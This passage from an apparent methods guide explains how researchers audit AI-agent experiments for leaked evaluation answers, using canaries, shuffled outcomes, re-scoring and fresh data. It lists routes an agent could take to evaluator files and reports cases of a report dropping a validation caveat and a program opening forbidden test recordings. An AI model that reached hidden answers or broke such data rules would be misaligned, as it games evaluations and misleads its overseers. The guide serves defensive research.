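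Long runs produce more logs than a person can read. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models build AI agents, searches files, model calls and event logs for suspicious strings, and a person then reads every match in context. Across seven tasks, the search produced 348 matches, all false alarms. One of the flagged phrases was "ground truth", which the agents had used for their own test cases. The search is deliberately oversensitive, but it can still miss an answer the agent has reworded or recalculated.

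A language model can do some of this reading. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), an auditing agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 reads the files from each finished run and looks for data files that contain answers and for many different guesses at the same problem. Such auditors can miss omissions. In one case from *DiscoveryAgent*, a report had dropped a warning that the same validation set was used both to choose the model and to evaluate it, and all three auditors missed the omission.

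### Planting secrets

Logs record what the generator did, but a route to the evaluator's files may be open even if the generator didn't use it. An experimenter can look for such routes by planting secrets, known as canaries, among those files and trying to reach them from the generator's side.

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) describe an audit of this kind from September 2026. EnvOS tests agents on software whose records change during a task, such as an appointment that moves to another clinic. An agent that could read the evaluator's files might learn of the change in advance. The researchers planted five canaries and made 28 attempts to reach them.

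| Where the attempt came from | Attempts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account on the operating system | 15 | Opening the canary files, following a planted link to them, inspecting running processes, querying the database |
| The agent's browser | 8 | Requesting local files, calling the addresses that control the test, jumping to a site outside the allowed list |
| The model itself | 5 | Asking the model to fetch the canaries and report them |

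None of the attempts succeeded. The researchers saved each attempt and what it returned so that others can check the verdict. The requests to the model went through the same software as a real run, which matters because a route may be open to the agent's tools but closed to a person testing from another account. However, for 1,591 of Claude Sonnet 5's tool calls, the software logged only the tool's name, so the evidence that those calls stayed within bounds is the account's permissions.

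Canaries can also stay in place during the real experiment. For the postage test, the experimenter could add a fictitious parcel to each copy of the price list, with a different odd price in each, and exclude these parcels from the scoring. If a search of the prompts, notes and programs finds £7,413.29, the experimenter knows which copy leaked. One canary should go in a file that the generator is supposed to read, to confirm that the search can find it.

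A canary exposes copied text, but it would not expose a generator that learned from pass-or-fail answers, or one that used the results file to choose its nominations and copied nothing else from it.

### Replacing the outcomes with random ones

Random outcomes can expose a generator that uses results without copying them. The experimenter shuffles the passes and failures among the programs in the pool, so that 10% still pass but chance alone decides which. The shuffled results replace the real ones everywhere. The generator then starts again with an empty memory and makes 200 nominations, and the experimenter counts how many passed according to the shuffled list.

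Skill can't raise this count, because the listed results no longer have anything to do with the code. A generator that only reads code should score 20 on average, however good it is. If the pool is much larger than 200, the standard deviation is

√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.2.

A count of 60 would be more than nine standard deviations too high, and the probability of getting it by chance is below one in ten trillion, so the generator must have received information about the shuffled results. The expected count would be about 60 if the generator took 44 nominations from the list and made the other 156 without it.

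Small leaks are harder to detect. Chance alone produces 29 or more passes in just under 3% of trials, so 29 is a reasonable threshold for suspecting a leak. A generator that took five nominations from the list would average 24.5 passes and reach 29 only about one time in six. Repeating the test with ten separate shuffles would make this leak easier to detect, because the expected total would be 245 with the leak and 200 without it, with a standard deviation of about 13.

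The test misses a route if the real outcomes still travel along it. The generator then follows the real results, which are unrelated to the shuffled ones, and the count stays near 20. This can happen in several ways:

- The model's training data included the real results.
- Someone who had seen the real results rewrote the prompt before the test.
- The experimenter overlooked a backup, a note or a derived file.
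- A scoring call still runs the real test instead of looking up the shuffled result.
- A submitted program reads hidden data only when the evaluator runs it.

A capable model might also notice that a listed "pass" belongs to an obviously broken program and stop trusting the file.

A count near 20 can even come from a generator that was shown the outcomes and did not use them. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had language models choose genes to switch off, looking for those with a strong effect on a cell. The models chose 128 genes in each of five rounds and saw the results after each round. In a control version, the researchers shuffled the results among the genes before showing them to the model, but still counted hits using the true results.

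Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 hits in one dataset and 78.8 in another when given real results, and 57.6 and 79.4 when given random ones. Picking genes at random would have found about 23 hits in the first dataset, so the model was relying on what it already knew about genes. Newer models behave differently. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), withholding the results lowered the performance of every language model tested. An experimenter should therefore run the control on the same model as the main experiment. A negative result is evidence that the model didn't use the information, but the model may still have had access to it.

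### Did the nominations follow the scores?

Nominations can change after a shuffle even if the generator didn't follow the outcomes. The shuffle may have changed the order of lines in a file, or the model may give different answers to identical prompts. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by changing one feature of the stored record at a time. Suppose the record lists strategy A with a score of 0.9, followed by strategy B with 0.1. Three rules would all choose A but respond differently when the record changes.

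| Record | Follows the scores | Prefers the name A | Takes the first line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | A | A |
| Scores swapped between A and B | B | A | A |
| Whole lines moved, so that B comes first | A | A | B |

To allow for random variation, Xu and colleagues run the model twice on each version of the record. They subtract the average disagreement between runs on the same version from the average disagreement between runs on different versions. If the model's choices differ 12% of the time when the records are identical and 30% of the time when the scores are swapped, the swap accounts for 18 percentage points.

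In tests of language models, swapping the scores changed the decisions, but moving whole lines did not. Line order did matter in a separate test where the agent could keep only a limited memory of its records. An experimenter whose generator writes summaries for later sessions should therefore test both changes.

### Scoring again with separate code

If the scores themselves are in doubt, the experimenter can recalculate them with code that shares nothing with the original evaluator. Kadu and colleagues wrote such a scorer for EnvOS and ran it on 76 archived episodes. Its results never contradicted the original scores, but it could not settle 46 individual checks because the episodes contained too little evidence. The researchers report those checks as unresolved and do not count them as agreement.

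The same team wrote both programs, and both relied on the same archive, so an error in the archive could have affected both programs equally. Meiklejohn found an example of this in the song project, where one check compared a recorded value with the same value recalculated from a stored file. The two values matched because both came from the same contaminated calculation.

Kadu and colleagues also tested their audits on records that an outside AI agent had deliberately corrupted. The audits caught 25 of 39 corrupted records, while simple log checks caught 4. The audits accepted 12 corrupted records as clean and rejected 3 of 16 sound ones, although the researchers dispute 19 of the verdicts that the outside agent expected. In a separate test, every checking tool accepted a log from which the researchers had cut an agent's later steps. An auditor should therefore confirm that a log is complete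 before drawing conclusions from what is missing, for example by having the software number entries as it writes them.

### Repeating the test on fresh data

Leaked answers are correct, so separate code cannot expose them, and the experimenter also needs new hidden data. For the postage test, that means a new pool in which 10% of the programs pass and the results are unrelated to the old ones. Suppose 60 of the generator's 200 nominations passed in the first pool. If only 22 pass in the new one, the generator's success almost certainly depended on something specific to the first pool. If 58 pass, the leak probably made little difference.

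A smaller drop is harder to interpret because the new programs may be harder to judge, as the new ImageNet images probably were. The experimenter can check this with a second generator that never had access to the first results. If its success rate falls by the same amount, the new programs are probably harder to judge. Without new data, the reproduction test with short prompts can reveal severe overfitting, but not a small leak.

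### Measuring how much a leak mattered

Randomised exposure can separate a leak's effect from differences in difficulty. In LeakScale, where Singh trained two copies of each model on opposite halves of the answers, every task was exposed for one copy and unexposed for the other. The effect of the leak is the average, over all tasks, of

accuracy of the exposed copy − accuracy of the unexposed copy.

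Singh compares each task only with itself, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect the comparison. The smallest of the four effects was 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 3.7 points. The interval does not account for how much the result might change if Singh retrained the copies.

Exposure still raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.3 points after Singh paraphrased the tasks, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points after Singh changed the database layout or programming interface but kept the underlying problem. Rewording test questions is therefore not enough to undo the effect of a leak.

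LeakScale exposed the models to answers through training, but the same design would work for a results file. The experimenter could split the pool of postage programs at random, then let one copy of the generator read the results for the first half and another copy read the results for the second. Both copies would then judge pairs from both halves. Each pair would contain one passing and one failing program from the same half, and the copies would pick the one they expect to pass. If they are right for 71% of the pairs whose results they have read and 58% of the others, exposure raised accuracy by 13 percentage points. The 58% estimates the generator's own skill, compared with 50% for guessing.

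The deliberate exposure should resemble the accidental one. Singh's training data presented each answer in two formats and repeated each format 32 times. Training on that data may affect a generator very differently from giving it access to a file that it might never open.

### A registered comparison with a blinded rater

A human rater who knows where a candidate came from may favour it. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, when they studied whether steering a crystal-structure generator by experts' preferences produced structures that a person would prefer to the unsteered generator's.

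Okabe and colleagues ran three evaluations with 1,885 pairs in total, and registered the plan for each before starting it. In the main comparison, each pair contained one steered and one unsteered structure generated from the same random starting point. The rater saw predictions of the electrons' energy levels for both structures, side by side in random order, and chose one or declared a tie. The researchers registered which steered generator would be the main one before its evaluation produced any results. Nobody looked at the results until all the votes were in, so early votes could not influence the choice of generator or the decision to stop.

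The rater preferred the steered structure in 150 of 231 decided pairs, or 65%, and declared 98 ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives 60.5%, a calculation that the researchers had also registered in advance. They then checked the blinding itself:

| Check | Problem it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do choices change over the course of the evaluation? | The rater tires or gradually learns to recognise one source | No detectable change |
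| Does the rater judge repeated pairs the same way? | Careless or arbitrary choices | The same decision every time |
| Does the rater favour the left or the right? | A habit unrelated to the structures | No detectable preference |

The rater was one of the study's authors and may have wanted the steered program to win. A rater who could recognise that program's structures from the start could pass all three checks. Asking the rater to guess the source of each structure would test for recognition more directly. A numerical score, which the rater could not influence, also favoured the steered structures, but in a smaller share of pairs (57%).

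An experimenter could use the same design for postage programs if a person had to judge their quality. The experimenter would first register the number of nominations and the analysis, then give the rater the nominated programs mixed with randomly chosen ones, without labels.

### Why a clean audit cannot prove that nothing leaked

An audit can test only some of the routes a leak could take, so it may miss the leak. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how often a limited audit does so. They trained language models on invented secrets and, in most cases, trained them to refuse requests for the secrets. For 48 combinations of secret and model, they tried all 4,096 prompts on a fixed list. In 30 of them, at least one prompt made the model reveal the secret.

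An auditor who tried only 256 of the prompts, chosen at random, would on average miss the leak in 41% of those 30 combinations. Most of the misses come from 13 combinations in which seven or fewer prompts revealed the secret. If only one prompt reveals it, the auditor would have to try 3,892 of the 4,096 for a 95% chance of finding it. After 256 prompts without a leak, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 46 of the 4,096 would reveal the secret.

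These leaks were secrets in a model's answers, and evaluator leakage is even harder to audit. Feng and Stiller could sample at random from a complete list of prompts, but an experimenter looking for evaluator leakage has no complete list of routes and tests those that come to mind. So 28 failed attempts like those in the EnvOS audit do not support any percentage.

Feng and Stiller also prove that, for programs in general, certifying that no prompt causes a leak is co-NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Anyone who has a prompt that causes a leak can confirm the leak quickly by running it.

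The result can also depend on how the auditor runs the model. One combination leaked when Feng and Stiller ran the prompts in groups of eight, but not when they ran them one at a time. An audit should therefore use the same settings as the experiment. Its report should list the routes tested, the method and the date, and if no leak was found, state that these tests found none.

### What to do after finding a leak

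Before running the generator again, the experimenter should delete everything derived from the leaked outcomes. The song project described in *The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) shows how much a clean-up can miss. The research program was learning to tell whether two recordings were performances of the same song. It divided pairs of recordings at random between training and testing and reported a clean split. But performance A could appear with B in training and with C in the test, so the program could score well by recognising A.

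Meiklejohn abandoned that attempt and began a second with stricter written rules. One rule prohibited opening 25 of the recordings until the method was finished, but the software didn't enforce it, and the program opened 22 of them during development. Meiklejohn also told the program to remove every file from the first attempt, and it cleared the main project folder.

After Meiklejohn had abandoned the second attempt too, an inventory found 1,120 generated files from the two attempts in reusable storage outside that folder. They were 325 track summaries, 320 files of measurements from sliding time windows, 204 files about improvised passages and 271 others. A later attempt had already loaded 131 of them while calculating a threshold, and nobody could have known their effect before the inventory. Removing them changed the threshold only slightly and made no material difference to the affected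 results.

Some of the 1,120 files came from the leak. Others were unusable because the program had treated the first and last 90 seconds of every track as composed music and the rest as improvisation, which was often wrong. Meiklejohn removed both kinds together because neither was fit for reuse in the upcoming work. The program did not have a complete record of where the files had come from. If the software records each file's sources when creating it, an experimenter can find and delete the files derived from leaked data without discarding everything else.

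Deleting files does not undo what people and agents have learned from them. Meiklejohn points out that starting a new Git branch, forgetting the exact score or giving the work to another agent does not make a test independent again if its results have shaped the method. The data can still serve other purposes. For example, a concert recording that helped tune the song recogniser can be used as training data, or to help answer an unrelated question about removing crowd noise.

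If the experimenter can count the queries, the original result may still support a claim about search. The claim "this generator can pick passing programs from their code" would become "with 50 runs of the hidden test, this generator found 20 passing programs". The count must include queries made by people and in earlier sessions, and if the logs are incomplete, it is only a minimum. If the generator read the whole results file, it effectively queried every program in the pool, so its success is of little interest even as a search result.

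To claim prediction again, an experimenter usually needs to test the program on unseen data. Each new concert provides such data for the song recogniser, but once the results have influenced the method, that concert counts as development data for all later versions. Meiklejohn's rebuilt system keeps all recordings of a concert together, hides the song labels until scoring and permanently records which version has had access to each test. If the collection is fixed, Meiklejohn recommends using the opened recordings freely for debugging and keeping a small group sealed to test one finished candidate.
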